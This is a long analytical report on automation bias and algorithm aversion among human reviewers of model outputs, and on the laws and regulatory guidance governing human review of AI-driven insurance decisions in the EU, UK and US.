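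Anchoring is the pull of the first number a person sees, whether it comes from a computer, a colleague or last year's accounts. Psychologists measure it by the weight a person gives to advice:

weight = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate).

If an underwriter would have charged £10,000, sees a model's price of £6,000 and settles on £8,000, the underwriter has given the model's price a weight of 0.5. That weight may be sensible, or even too low, if the model is more accurate than the underwriter. It becomes a problem when the underwriter gives bad figures about as much weight as good ones. Anchoring matters most for prices and reserves, where a reviewer can move halfway towards an error without deciding to accept it.

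### Why people stop checking

One explanation for automation bias is that people use the system's answer to save themselves work. Suppose it takes ten minutes to check a claim properly. If the model is wrong on 20% of claims, the handler finds an error every 50 minutes on average. If the model is wrong on 2%, finding one takes more than eight hours. A more accurate model therefore makes each check less rewarding, although the errors that remain may be just as expensive.

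In medical experiments, people cut back on checks in this way. Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues (2017), in *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, had 120 participants prescribe drugs with computer alerts. Wrong or missing alerts increased omission errors by 25% to 33% compared with no alerts, depending on the version of the task. The rate of commission errors was between 52% and 66%. In such tasks, fewer people open the relevant drug references with a faulty system than with none, and those who spend less time reading the references make more errors.

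Divided attention is another common explanation, but the evidence for it is mixed. According to *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety*, clinicians are least likely to catch a system's errors when it has generally been reliable, when they are doing several tasks at once and at the end of a shift. But interruptions and harder tasks made no difference to automation bias in the prescribing experiment. A 2017 review by the health informatics researchers David Lyell and Enrico Coiera also found the bias among people doing a single task, so reducing distractions probably would not eliminate it among an insurer's reviewers.

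People also come to trust a system that is usually right. Lyell and Coiera, quoted in Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin's *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), reported that participants made significantly more of these errors with a system that was always highly accurate than with one whose accuracy varied. People may trust a system with a good reputation even before using it. A 2010 review cited by Jovchevski and colleagues found more bias when a system recommends a specific action than when it only supports the analysis. If that holds in insurance, underwriters will be more likely to follow a system's error when it recommends declining an applicant than when it only lists the applicant's risk factors.

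Generative AI may strengthen this trust because it states its mistakes fluently and confidently. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI in clinical reasoning, considers this plausible but found no study that tested it directly. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* cites a randomised trial in which physicians using a state-of-the-art language model showed significant automation bias in their diagnoses.

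Finally, people check less when they think someone else is responsible for the result. Kupfer, Prassl and colleagues (2023) summarise evidence from flight simulators in *Check the box!*, a study of personnel selection. Holding people responsible for their overall performance, or for the accuracy of their decisions, reduced automation bias, but crews were as prone to it as people deciding alone. A second signature on a refusal may also add little if each underwriter assumes the other has read the file.

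### Experiments with pilots and doctors

In the classic experiment, Mosier, Palmer and Degani (1992), in *Electronic Checklists*, studied how pilots in a flight simulator dealt with an engine fire. An automated checklist wrongly told pilots to shut down the engine that was not on fire, although the cockpit instruments contradicted it. Jovchevski and colleagues report that 75% of the pilots using it shut down the wrong engine, compared with 25% of those using a traditional checklist. They do not give the number of pilots, and percentages this round could come from as few as four crews in each group, in which case the gap could easily be due to chance.

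Later medical research gives a smaller figure. *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) cites Lyell and Coiera's review for the estimate that a faulty decision-support system makes a wrong clinical judgement 26% more likely. This is a relative increase, so if doctors would get 20 decisions in 100 wrong without the system, they would get about 25 wrong with it.

A much larger effect appeared when Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms, an experiment that *Augmentation or erosion?* describes in detail. The radiologists assigned each image to a standard category after seeing a suggestion that they believed came from a new AI product. The researchers had written the suggestions. They made the first ten correct to establish the system's credibility, and 12 of the remaining 40 wrong.

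| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

When the suggestion was wrong, even the most experienced radiologists misread more than half of the images. The table does not show how well they would have done without suggestions, so part of each gap may reflect help from the correct ones. It is also impossible to tell how much the ten correct suggestions at the start contributed, because every radiologist saw them.

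Rosbach and colleagues asked 28 pathology experts, most with over 15 years' experience, to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images without AI help. Two weeks later, the experts estimated the same images again while seeing the estimates of a real AI, which was highly accurate on about half of the images and substantially wrong on the rest. With no time limit, the experts' average error fell from 13.6 percentage points alone to 11.7 with the AI.

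A certain genetic test needs at least 25% tumour cells, so the researchers also counted how often the experts placed an image on the correct side of that threshold. In 38 of the 560 assisted estimates (about 7%), an expert who had been right without the AI followed it to the wrong side. In 29 others, an expert who had been wrong followed it to the correct side. These switches did slightly more harm than good at the threshold, even though the AI improved the average estimate. The same could happen in insurance if a model improves the average estimate of risk but misleads underwriters near the score at which they refuse cover.

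The 7% probably understates how often the experts gave way to wrong AI output, because the 560 estimates include many on which the AI was right or the expert was wrong from the start. But the experts never repeated the task without the AI, so some of the 38 might have changed from right to wrong anyway.

These errors were equally frequent with and without a ten-second countdown, at 19 in 280 estimates each. They were larger with the countdown, averaging 27.8 percentage points compared with 19.4 without it, but with so few cases the difference could be chance. The evidence is stronger that the experts relied more on the AI when rushed. Across all the estimates, their final figures reflected a weight of 0.44 on the AI's figure and 0.55 on their own earlier one. The weight on the AI's figure was 0.41 without the countdown and 0.48 with it.

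More experienced pathologists relied on the AI less, as did the more experienced radiologists in the other study. However, Jovchevski and colleagues mention a 1998 flight study in which experienced pilots made more omission errors than inexperienced ones. Experience may help a reviewer reject a bad suggestion but not notice a missing one. Confidence is not a reliable safeguard either, because the pathologists felt surer of their answers with the AI than without it, and they relied on it more when they felt sure.

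### Checking figures and identifying aircraft

The largest of these experiments used a task much like checking data that software has extracted from a claim. Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, showed 2,784 online workers ten tables from company reports. Each table came with a figure for the company's greenhouse gas emissions, supposedly extracted by an AI, and the worker had to judge whether it was correct. The researchers scored the answers for the last seven tables, four of which came with a wrong figure.

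Half of the workers only had to mark a figure as wrong, while the other half also had to enter the right one. The extra work made the second group less willing to object. They let more wrong figures through but rejected fewer right ones, so their overall accuracy was no worse, at 68% compared with 66% for the first group.

The balance could be different at an insurer, where most outputs are right. Suppose a model produces 950 right answers and 50 wrong ones, and a requirement to enter the correct figure lowers the share of wrong answers that reviewers detect from 60% to 50% and the share of right answers they override from 4% to 2%. Reviewers would miss five more errors but override 19 right answers instead of 38. Whether the insurer gains depends on how much each kind of error costs.

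The workers caught some types of error far more often than others. They spotted 82% of figures with mistyped digits and about 77% of those copied from the wrong year or category, but only 31% of those that required them to apply a definition to see the mistake. If claims handlers are similar, they will usually notice that software has turned £1,250 into £1,520, but will often miss that it has applied the wrong policy definition to a leak.

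Showing workers three right or three wrong figures at the start did not change how they treated later ones, so trust may take more than three cases to build or lose. A bonus of 75p for the most accurate 10% did not improve accuracy, although a larger or more attainable one might have. Workers who had expressed more scepticism about AI in a survey a week earlier were more accurate because they let fewer errors through, although they also rejected more figures that were right. Fewer than half of the workers had taken that survey, and the researchers could not assign attitudes at random, so sceptics may have differed from other workers in other ways.

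Kahn and colleagues compared 236 US Army cadets at West Point with 702 university-educated members of the public aged 25 or under from several countries. Participants had a few seconds to decide whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile from the shape of its wings and tail. They then received advice, labelled as coming from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. In the easier rounds with AI advice, the cadets switched to a wrong answer 3.9% of the time and the public 9.0%. When counting only the rounds in which the AI was wrong, the rates were 8.3% and 18.2% after adjusting for differences between the groups.

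The cadets also paid attention to how well tested the adviser was. They changed their answers in 8.5% of trials when told it had been extensively tested, and in 4.6% when told it was still being tested. The public hardly distinguished between the two descriptions. Kahn and colleagues think that military training may explain the cadets' better judgement, but they cannot prove it, because the cadets were better at the task to begin with, getting 77% of the practice rounds right compared with 52%, and took part in 2025, three years after the public.

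### Underwriters who gave way

Commercial casualty underwriters insure businesses against liability for harm to other people. Larzelere (2021), in *The Cognitive and Emotional Reactions of Commercial Casualty Insurance Underwriters*, surveyed 46 of them about predictive models. Of the 28 who used such tools, 24 had at some point used a result they disagreed with, and 16 of those said it frustrated them. Yet only one of the 28 said they could never override the tool, while ten said they always could and 17 said they sometimes could.

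The underwriters gave several reasons, and not all of them reflect automation bias. Some said that their guidelines required them to use the result, so their employer had effectively let the model decide. Others lacked the time to ask for approval or did not feel strongly enough to do so. One underwriter with 25 years' experience did not know enough about claims in a particular state to overrule the model, and deferring to it in that case seems reasonable.

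More worryingly, seven underwriters said they now put less work into each risk because they would have to follow the model's output anyway. An underwriter who stops studying the file loses the knowledge needed to justify an override. The insurer may then conclude from the lack of overrides that its staff agree with the model.

A survey of this size is weak evidence. Even in a random sample, 24 out of 28 users would be consistent with a true figure anywhere from about 69% to 94%, and this sample was not random. Larzelere recruited the users from 77 personal contacts, after becoming frustrated with a rigid scoring tool at a former employer. The survey also asked whether an underwriter had ever given way, so someone who did it once counts the same as someone who does it every day. The answers therefore don't show that underwriters "often" gave way, as Larzelere concludes. Nobody checked how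 the policies turned out, so the underwriters may have been right to give way.

Larzelere wrote that there was almost no research on how these underwriters work with predictive models. The survey adds a little, but it relies on what respondents remember doing. Unlike the experiments with radiologists and pathologists, it did not test whether they can tell a model's wrong outputs from its right ones.

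### Rejecting a model that is right

Algorithm aversion is the opposite tendency, to reject a system's output even when it is better than one's own judgement. The best-known evidence comes from experiments published in 2015 by Berkeley Dietvorst and colleagues, who found that people avoided an algorithm after seeing it make mistakes, even when it clearly outperformed human judgement. People seem to forgive a person's mistakes more readily than a computer's.

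Ignoring a model after one visible mistake can be expensive. Suppose a pricing model gets 5% of cases badly wrong, while an underwriter gets 20% badly wrong. The underwriter sees the model quote an absurd price for a bakery and ignores it for the next 200 bakeries. On average, 40 of those bakeries will get bad prices instead of 10. The underwriter was right about the first bakery, but that mistake was little evidence of how the model would do on the others.

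Newer experiments also find people reluctant to change their minds. Kahn and colleagues report that cadets rejected correct AI advice in 44.4% of trials and the public in 45.1%, far more often than either group followed wrong advice. These figures probably overstate aversion to AI advice. Kahn and colleagues say they analysed advice that contradicted the participant's first answer, but their count of 1,592 trials for the public is close to the total number of easier rounds with AI advice (about 702 × 5 × 45%, or 1,580). The figures therefore seem to include people who kept a correct answer because the AI agreed with it. They also acknowledge that someone may keep their answer from self-confidence rather than distrust of the AI.

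Whether reviewers follow wrong output or reject correct output may depend partly on when they see it. In the aircraft experiment, participants committed to an answer before they received the advice, and mostly kept to it. The radiologists saw the suggestion before they had settled on an answer, and often followed it when it was wrong. The tasks differed in too many other ways for this comparison to prove that timing matters, but it fits the research, which suggests that people tend to follow wrong output when the system is usually right, checking is slow and they have not yet formed a view, and to reject correct output when they already have their own answer or have recently seen the system fail.

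An insurer's reviewers can both accept wrong model output and reject correct output, and reducing one error can increase the other. In Beck and colleagues' study, sceptical workers caught more of the AI's mistakes but also rejected more of its correct figures. An insurer that warns its reviewers about automation bias should therefore track their false override rate as well as their detection rate.

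### How far the results apply to insurance

Many experiments on automation bias use people with little reason to care about the answer. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) notes that five of the studies that found the bias recruited workers from Amazon's online marketplace for tasks in which they had no stake or expertise. Three studies of experts doing realistic work found much weaker evidence of the bias, and the four that found none all used experts on suitable tasks. These results give some hope that experienced underwriters would be less prone to it, but the radiologists were also experts and still followed many wrong suggestions.

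The difference may be how easily a person can verify the output. An adjuster can check an invoice total against the invoice, just as the workers in Beck and colleagues' study could compare digits. No document shows the correct premium for a chemical plant or the final cost of a brain injury, so a reviewer has less to check the model's figure against. Insurers most want experienced staff for these harder reviews.

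Wrong outputs were also far more common in these experiments than they should be at an insurer. They made up 30% of the later mammogram suggestions and four of the seven scored emissions figures. If people check less when a system is usually right, a reviewer who sees one error in 50 cases may miss a larger share of errors than the participants did. But an underwriter who has used the same model for years may know its weaknesses, which participants had little chance to learn in a short experiment.

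Delayed feedback probably makes both errors harder to correct. A pilot who shuts down the wrong engine finds out within seconds, but an underwriter learns of bad acceptances late and rarely learns of wrongful refusals. Over time, the underwriter could therefore become too suspicious of the model's acceptances while continuing to trust its refusals. None of these experiments tested that prediction.

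For reserves, anchoring is probably the greater danger, because actuaries adjust figures more often than they accept or reject them. Suppose a model estimates the final cost of a year's accidents at £60 million, while an actuary would have estimated £70 million if she had studied the claims first. If she gives the model's figure a weight of 0.44, as the pathologists did, she will settle on £65.6 million. That would be a good compromise if the model used information she lacked, but it would leave the reserve £4.4 million short if the model did not account for a change in the law that she knew about.

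## Which decisions the law requires a person to make or review

Many laws require insurers to involve a person in decisions about customers, although reviewers often miss a model's mistakes. The strictest require a person to make the decision. Others let the customer ask for human review, or require the insurer to supervise its models but don't require a person to review each case.

| Rule | What it covers | Required human role | Status in December 2026 |
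|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 1120 | Whether medical treatment is necessary | A doctor or other qualified health professional decides | In force |
| EU GDPR, Article 22 | Automated decisions with serious effects on individuals | A person decides unless an exception applies, and then usually reviews on request | In force, with changes under negotiation |
| UK Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 | Automated decisions with serious effects on individuals | A person reviews on request, with stricter rules for health data | In force |
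| EU AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | AI for life and health pricing and risk assessment of individuals | Trained staff oversee the system and can override it | Applies from 2 December 2027 |
| EIOPA's Opinion | Most other insurance AI in the EU | The board, control functions and staff oversee it | Current guidance |
| NAIC model bulletin | Insurers' AI in US states that have adopted it | Managers run a written oversight programme | Guidance in many states |
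| Colorado and New York insurance rules | External data and models, mainly in pricing and underwriting | Directors and managers oversee and test them | In effect |

### Denials that a person must decide

The strictest rules are in American health insurance. Before agreeing to pay for treatment, an insurer often checks whether the patient needs it. California's SB 1120, in force since January 2025, lets insurers use AI in this check, but a licensed doctor, or another licensed health professional competent in the clinical issue, must decide whether the treatment is medically necessary. The software must consider the patient's own history and cannot rely solely on group data. The law bars AI from denying, delaying or modifying treatment on grounds of medical necessity, which leaves insurers more freedom to automate approvals.

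Several other states passed similar laws in 2025, but the differences in their wording could matter a good deal. Nebraska's LB 77 prohibits an algorithm from being the "sole basis" for such a denial. Texas's SB 815 prohibits an automated system from making an adverse decision, even in part. Arizona's HB 2175 requires a medical director to review each denial individually and use independent medical judgement. If a doctor glanced at an algorithm's recommendation and signed the denial, an insurer in Nebraska could argue that the doctor's agreement was a second basis for the decision. That argument would be weaker in Texas, and in Arizona the insurer would have to show that the doctor had formed an independent view.

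Many patients fall outside these state laws. Federal law largely overrides state insurance law when an employer pays its workers' medical claims itself, and most Americans with health cover through an employer are in such plans.

New Jersey's bill A5494 concerns property, motor and flood claims, where the obvious reviewer is a claims handler. A handler's review may protect the customer less than a doctor's, because a doctor has professional duties to patients that are independent of the insurer, while a handler's main duties are to the employer. A state law would also have limited effect on flood claims, because most American home flood insurance comes from a federal programme with its own claims rules.

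### Human review at the customer's request

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers decisions that are made solely by automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. AK Europa (2026), which represents Austria's Chamber of Labour in Brussels, describes it as a general ban with exceptions. Bird & Bird's *CJEU confirms preparatory acts can be automated individual decisions*, a law-firm briefing, lists exceptions for decisions that are necessary for a contract, that EU or national law specifically authorises, or to which the customer explicitly consents. An insurer that relies on the contract or on consent must let the customer obtain human intervention, give their side and contest the decision. If the decision uses health data, the insurer generally needs explicit consent or a law that serves a substantial public interest.

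The article applies to fixed rules as well as AI, so it covers a rule that declines every applicant over 75. It protects only individuals, so a company has no rights under it when an insurer refuses to cover its factory. Not every price change counts as significant. An extra £5 on a motor premium probably doesn't, though a refusal of compulsory motor insurance probably does.

The hardest question is when a decision is "solely" automated. In CJEU's *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the SCHUFA judgment, the EU's highest court considered the case of a woman who was refused a loan after the lender received her score from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied the score and the lender made the decision. The Court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Noerr's *ECJ judgment on SCHUFA score*, another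 law-firm briefing, explains that the Court read "decision" broadly enough to include a calculated probability. A narrower reading could have left the customer without protection, because the agency would not have made a decision and the lender would not have known how the score was calculated.

An insurer that buys fraud scores could be in the same position as the lender. If its handlers deny 97 of every 100 claims that score above 0.80, the company that supplies the scores might be making automated decisions about people with whom it has no contract, and would then need one of the exceptions. SCHUFA had the same problem. The Court sent the case back to a court in Wiesbaden to decide whether a German exemption applied, according to Michalsons, a law firm.

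The Court did not set a percentage at which reliance becomes strong. A denial rate of 97% could mean that handlers click through the files, or that they study each one and find the score is nearly always right. To show the second, an insurer would need evidence of what its handlers read and what they did when the score was wrong.

The judgment concerned a score that passed between two companies. Lawyers disagree about how far its reasoning applies when a reviewer follows a model inside one company. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, read it broadly, arguing that a decision may still be automated under Article 22 if the model's output was decisive, even when the reviewer has real power to change the decision. On this reading, an insurer cannot avoid the article just by letting someone override the model.

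The EU may soon relax Article 22. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to digital law that would have replaced the customer's right with a statement of when companies may automate. It would also have let a company treat automation as necessary for a contract even if a person could make the same decision. The second change matters to insurers because underwriters could, at some cost, consider nearly every application that software now handles.

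The member states have resisted part of this. *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), by the digital rights network EDRi, found that the member states' first compromise appeared to drop the changes to the article's structure. The Council of the EU's later draft, *Digital Omnibus* (2026), dated 21 May, kept the customer's "right not to be subject to" automated decisions, but its explanatory text still said a company could automate a decision that a person could also take. The governments agreed their negotiating position in October, but White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* reports that talks must wait for the European Parliament. Rudl, in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (2026), expects Parliament's position in February. Until the institutions agree, the present Article 22 applies.

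The UK has already relaxed its version: since February 2026, the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 has let insurers automate significant decisions on almost any lawful ground if the decision uses no health or other sensitive data. Insurers must tell the customer about the decision and let them comment on it, have a person intervene and contest it. If the decision uses health data, the insurer needs explicit consent. Without consent, the decision must be necessary for a contract or required or authorised by law, and there must also be a substantial public interest. UK data protection law has a public-interest condition written for insurance, which may help life insurers meet the public-interest requirement.

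Under the UK Act, a decision is solely automated if it lacks "meaningful human involvement". The UK's data protection regulator expects a reviewer to consider all the available information, weigh up the system's recommendation, and have the authority and competence to reject it. Routinely approving recommendations does not count as meaningful involvement. An underwriter who has 40 seconds for each file would probably not meet this standard.

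This definition gives insurers a reason to overstate what their reviewers do. If a reviewer is meaningfully involved, the decision is not solely automated, and the customer loses the right to demand human intervention afterwards. If the regulator wrongly accepted a token reviewer's involvement as meaningful, the customer would therefore be worse off than with no reviewer.

Rights that people must request also correct few errors, because few people request them. KFF, an American health policy research group, found in *Claims Denials and Appeals in ACA Marketplace Plans in 2023* (2025) that customers appealed fewer than 1% of denied claims, and that insurers upheld 56% of the denials on appeal. Suppose an insurer denies 10,000 claims, 1,000 of them wrongly, and 100 customers appeal. If 44 appeals succeed, all against wrongful denials, 956 wrongful denials remain. Customers with strong cases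 may be more likely to appeal, so the success rate does not show that 44% of all denials were wrong.

### General oversight of models

The EU's AI Act classifies as high-risk the AI used to assess risk and set prices for individuals in life and health insurance. Its oversight rules were due to apply from August 2026, but Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains that the Digital Omnibus on AI, in force since July, postponed them to 2 December 2027. Systems already on the market by then will be subject to the rules only if someone substantially modifies them later. This gives life insurers a reason to introduce new systems before the deadline and avoid major changes afterwards, although keeping an outdated pricing model would also cost them money.

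The amended text in the European Commission's online guide, *Article 14*, requires the provider, which develops the system, to design it so that people can oversee it effectively. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, those people must be able to understand the system's limits, remain aware of automation bias, interpret and override the output, and stop the system. Article 26 requires the deployer, which uses the system, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

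Neither article requires a person to approve each premium or refusal. Article 14 requires two people to confirm a match before anyone acts on it, but only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising a face in a crowd. A life insurer could therefore comply with both articles by having a human on the loop. If the system refuses applicants by itself, Article 22 of the GDPR still applies.

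Some pricing models may not count as AI under the EU AI Act. EIOPA's *Opinion on AI Governance and Risk Management* (2025) quotes Commission guidelines excluding some systems that only speed up or approximate established methods, such as linear or logistic regression. The Act could therefore cover a neural network that prices life insurance but not a traditional formula used for the same purpose. EIOPA adds that insurance law requires proportionate governance of mathematical models whether or not the Act covers them.

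The Opinion mainly covers insurance AI that the Act does not class as high-risk, such as motor pricing and claims systems. It explains to national supervisors how to apply existing insurance law and creates no new duties. The board is responsible for the insurer's overall use of AI and needs to know enough about how the company uses it and what could go wrong. Compliance and audit staff check that this use is lawful. The actuarial function, which EU law requires insurers to have, is responsible for controls on AI within its remit, including the calculation of reserves and its opinion on underwriting policy. An insurer may outsource some oversight work but remains responsible for it.

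EIOPA's guidance is the main EU guidance on human oversight of AI in reserving, because a reserve for a whole portfolio is not a decision about an individual under Article 22 of the GDPR. Professional actuarial standards add further duties. EIOPA also expects insurers to give customers a way to complain, which can be the insurer's ordinary complaints procedure, and a plain explanation on request of how AI influenced a decision that materially affected them.

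EIOPA scales these expectations to a system's likely impact, and suggests more human oversight where a model is too complex to explain. Those could be the models that reviewers are least able to help with. If nobody can explain why a model doubled a premium, a reviewer would need outside evidence to check the increase, such as a surveyor's report or a simpler model's price for the same customer. EIOPA also recommends testing and stronger safeguards for these systems, which may help more than an extra reviewer.

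American insurance regulators have mostly chosen general oversight too. The National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC), through which state regulators coordinate, adopted a model bulletin on AI in December 2023, and about half the states had issued a version by 2025. Insurers must keep a written programme for governing their AI and are responsible for its decisions under existing law. How strict the controls should be depends partly on how much people are involved in the final decision, but the bulletin does not require a person to make that decision.

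Colorado prohibits insurers from using external consumer data, or models that rely on it, in ways that unfairly discriminate. Its governance regulation has applied to life insurers since 2023 and to private motor and health insurers since October 2025. New York's insurance regulator said in a July 2024 circular letter that it expects insurers to test underwriting and pricing systems for unfair discrimination, and that it holds boards and senior managers responsible for those systems. These rules are suited to errors that appear only in aggregate results, but they do little for a customer whose doctor's letter the software has misread.

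### The case for mandatory review, and the objections

The case for requiring a person to decide is strongest in health insurance, where a wrongful denial can cause harm that a later payment can't undo. The insurer saves money when it denies treatment, while the patient suffers most of the harm from a mistake and may be too ill to appeal. A doctor who must consider each denial can correct a mistake before it harms the patient.

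A mandate can also help customers by making denials more expensive than approvals. In the fraud example, *p* was the probability that a claim is fraudulent, *F* the cost of paying a fraudulent claim and *H* the cost of denying an honest one. If the law requires a review costing *c* before each denial, denying has the lower expected cost only when

*p* > (*H* + *c*) / (*F* + *H*).

Suppose *F* and *H* both equal the value of the claim and a review costs £40. The threshold for denying a £2,000 claim rises from 50% to 51%. For a £100 claim, it rises from 50% to 70%, so the insurer should pay many small claims that it would otherwise deny. This happens even if the reviewer agrees with every denial. Honest claimants gain, but so do some fraudulent ones, and other customers pay for the fraud through their premiums.

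Insurers and some state insurance commissioners object to laws that require human review. Reviews take time and money, and customers may wait longer for an answer if reviewers are scarce. Existing law already prohibits unfair claims practices, whether a person or software handles the claim, so a special rule for AI could penalise insurers that use accurate models without addressing careless work by human claims handlers. National insurers must also follow different wording in each state.

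The evidence on accuracy supports part of this objection. In the experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues pooled, adding a person lowered performance on average when the AI alone performed better than the person alone. A mandate to review every denial will cover some decisions where this is true. However, a law that requires review only of denials can improve outcomes for customers even if it increases the total number of errors. Suppose reviewers reverse 50 wrongful denials but also pay 60 claims that the model had rightly denied. Total errors rise by 10, but a legislature may reasonably prefer this result if a wrongful denial of treatment does much more harm than a mistaken payment.

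Existing law is also a weaker substitute for mandatory review than it seems. It usually works after a complaint, and a customer who doesn't know that software misread a document may never complain. This is a stronger reason to require review of serious denials than of every £100 repair bill, where a quick answer and an easy appeal may serve the customer better.

### Reasons for a human role other than accuracy

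Some people would want a human role even if a model made fewer errors than any reviewer, partly for accountability. A customer whom an insurer treats badly should be able to find someone who had the power to decide and must justify what they did. Unlike software, a person can lose a licence or explain the decision to a court as a witness.

Accountability does not always require a person to review each case. A board can be accountable for a fully automated system, as EIOPA expects it to be, and whoever chose the refusal threshold may bear more responsibility than an underwriter who saw one case. Accountability is therefore a strong reason to name a person responsible for the model, its threshold and its known weaknesses, but a weaker reason to have another employee sign every refusal.

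The customer may also deserve a hearing. Someone whose claim an insurer has denied as fraudulent may want to tell their story to a person who will listen and give reasons, even if the answer stays the same. A hearing often brings out new facts, and people tend to accept an unwelcome decision more readily when they think the process was fair.

This is a good argument for review on request, since many customers would rather have an instant quote than a hearing. The argument is weaker for decisions that customers do not know about or cannot contest in time. The reviewer must also be able to change the result, because a customer does not get a hearing from an employee who listens and then reads out the system's answer.

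A person can make an exception to a rule that the system has applied correctly. Suppose a policy requires claims within 30 days, and a widow reports a burst pipe on day 33 because her husband was dying in hospital. The system correctly marks the claim as late. A claims handler might pay it anyway, because the delay did not increase the damage and enforcing the deadline would be cruel. This differs from Meehl's broken-leg example, in which a new fact changes the forecast, because there is no forecast to correct in this case.

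An insurer could write an exception for hospital stays into the software, but nobody can list every good excuse in advance. The next late claimant might have been caring for a sick child. The objection to discretion is that it brings back the inconsistency that rules are meant to remove. Underwriters and adjusters already differ widely on identical files, and a confident, articulate customer may get an exception that a shy one does not. An insurer can limit this by recording why it made each exception and offering the same treatment to similar customers, including those who never asked. If the same exception recurs, it should probably become a rule.

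### Whether oversight rules legitimise bad systems

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Green (2022) examined 41 policies and argued that the evidence does not support their assumption that people can reliably catch an algorithm's mistakes. He thinks such policies can do harm by making a flawed system seem safe enough to use.

This could happen in insurance. Suppose 10% of a model's denials are wrong, and a regulator would reject the model for that reason. The insurer promises human review, and the regulator approves the model because it assumes reviewers will catch 90% of the wrongful denials, leaving 1% of the original denials wrong. If reviewers catch only 30%, 7% of the original denials remain wrong. Customers are better off than they would be with the model alone, but worse off than if the regulator had known the true detection rate and rejected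 the model.

Green's argument also weakens the other reasons for a human role. If oversight is poor, the customer may not get a real hearing, and an official who never makes exceptions does not make decisions more merciful. Green would require an agency to justify using the algorithm at all, and to produce evidence that the proposed oversight works, before the public reviews the plan. He does not conclude that algorithms should decide alone. Insurance regulators could ask for the same evidence before accepting human review as a safeguard. Customers can sometimes leave a private insurer for a competitor, which they cannot do with a government agency, but this is little help to someone whose insurer has just denied a claim.

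In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argues that blame for an automated system's failure often falls on a nearby person who had little control over it. Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, a human operator can absorb blame that would otherwise reach the technology and the company behind it. The underwriter who has 40 seconds for each file is in this position if an applicant sues, because the refusal carries her name and not those of the manager who set her pace or the team that built the model.

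Elish's argument is a serious objection to treating a reviewer's signature as proof of accountability. The best reply is to hold each party responsible for what it controls. A reviewer should be accountable for ignoring a clear medical letter, and the insurer for a workload that left no time to open it. Article 26 of the AI Act helps a little by requiring overseers to have authority and support as well as training. A doctor who signs denials under a law like California's could still be blamed for targets the insurer set, unless investigators also examine those targets.

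Laux and Ruschemeier make a narrower criticism of the AI Act. To their knowledge, Article 14 is the first provision of EU law to name a cognitive bias, automation bias, but it only requires providers to enable overseers to "remain aware" of it. A software company might think it complies by adding a warning to the manual. Awareness may not be enough, and an insurer can reduce the bias in other ways, such as lowering a reviewer's workload.

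Another problem is that the duty falls only on the provider, which controls the screen and the instructions, while the deployer controls staffing, pace and working conditions. Laux and Ruschemeier argue that deployers should share the duty because Article 26 requires them to provide necessary training and support. The gap matters most for an insurer that buys its software. An insurer that builds a life pricing system and uses it under its own name is both provider and deployer, so it has the duty itself.

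A breach would be difficult to prove, because a single wrong approval does not show automation bias. Laux and Ruschemeier expect courts to rely on expert witnesses, who could examine what training reviewers received and whether the time stamps on their decisions suggest inattention. People may also disagree about which decision was right. In Laux and Ruschemeier's example, a hiring system is supposed to select every group at a rate of at least 80% of the highest group's. If it picks three of ten women and four of ten men, the ratio is only 75%, but the employer might still think the process was fair. An insurer could face the same dispute over refusal rates.

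Reviewers may also trust a system too little. The Act mentions automation bias but not algorithm aversion, so a provider may find it safer to design a system that encourages reviewers to reject its output. Laux and Ruschemeier suggest that lawmakers may have preferred human mistakes to a shift of power towards machines. Such a mistake harms a sick applicant when a reviewer wrongly raises a premium that the model had set correctly.

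Laux and Ruschemeier draw one reply to this criticism from the Act itself. They argue that because Article 14 requires that people can oversee the system "effectively", a provider should have to check whether its oversight measures work, and a warning nobody heeds would not satisfy the law. This is a sensible reading, but no court has confirmed it. They also want the technical standards that will accompany the Act to refer to current research on automation bias. Their "gold standard" would be an experiment on each oversight arrangement, though they doubt that lawmakers would impose the cost on every high-risk system. A large life insurer could run such experiments more easily than most, because it has thousands of past applications to test its reviewers on.

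## Choosing which cases go to a person

The law specifies who must make a few insurance decisions, such as denials of medical treatment in California, and leaves most of the rest to the insurer. An insurer can make these choices in four steps: list the decisions, rate the harm a mistake in each could do, choose an arrangement for each, and write the rules that send particular cases to a reviewer. An insurer that skips to the last step may simply refer whatever its software can't process, which is how the systems Licklider called "semi-automatic" came about.

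### Listing the decisions and rating their impact

The list of what goes to a person should name outcomes, not systems. One claims system may pay, reduce or deny a claim, or send it for a fraud investigation, and a mistake in each outcome hurts different people. The list should also include tasks that nearly decide a claim, such as summarising a plumber's report.

EIOPA's Opinion asks insurers to assess the impact of each AI system before they choose safeguards. For customers, the criteria include how many people the system affects, how many of them are vulnerable, how sensitive the data is, how far the system acts by itself and whether it could discriminate. Financial inclusion also counts, so insurers should take more care with systems that handle compulsory insurance or insurance people need for ordinary life. For the insurer, the criteria are possible effects on its finances, legal obligations,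 reputation and ability to keep operating. An insurer can apply the same criteria to systems outside the Opinion's scope, such as life insurance pricing, as long as it also meets the AI Act's requirements.

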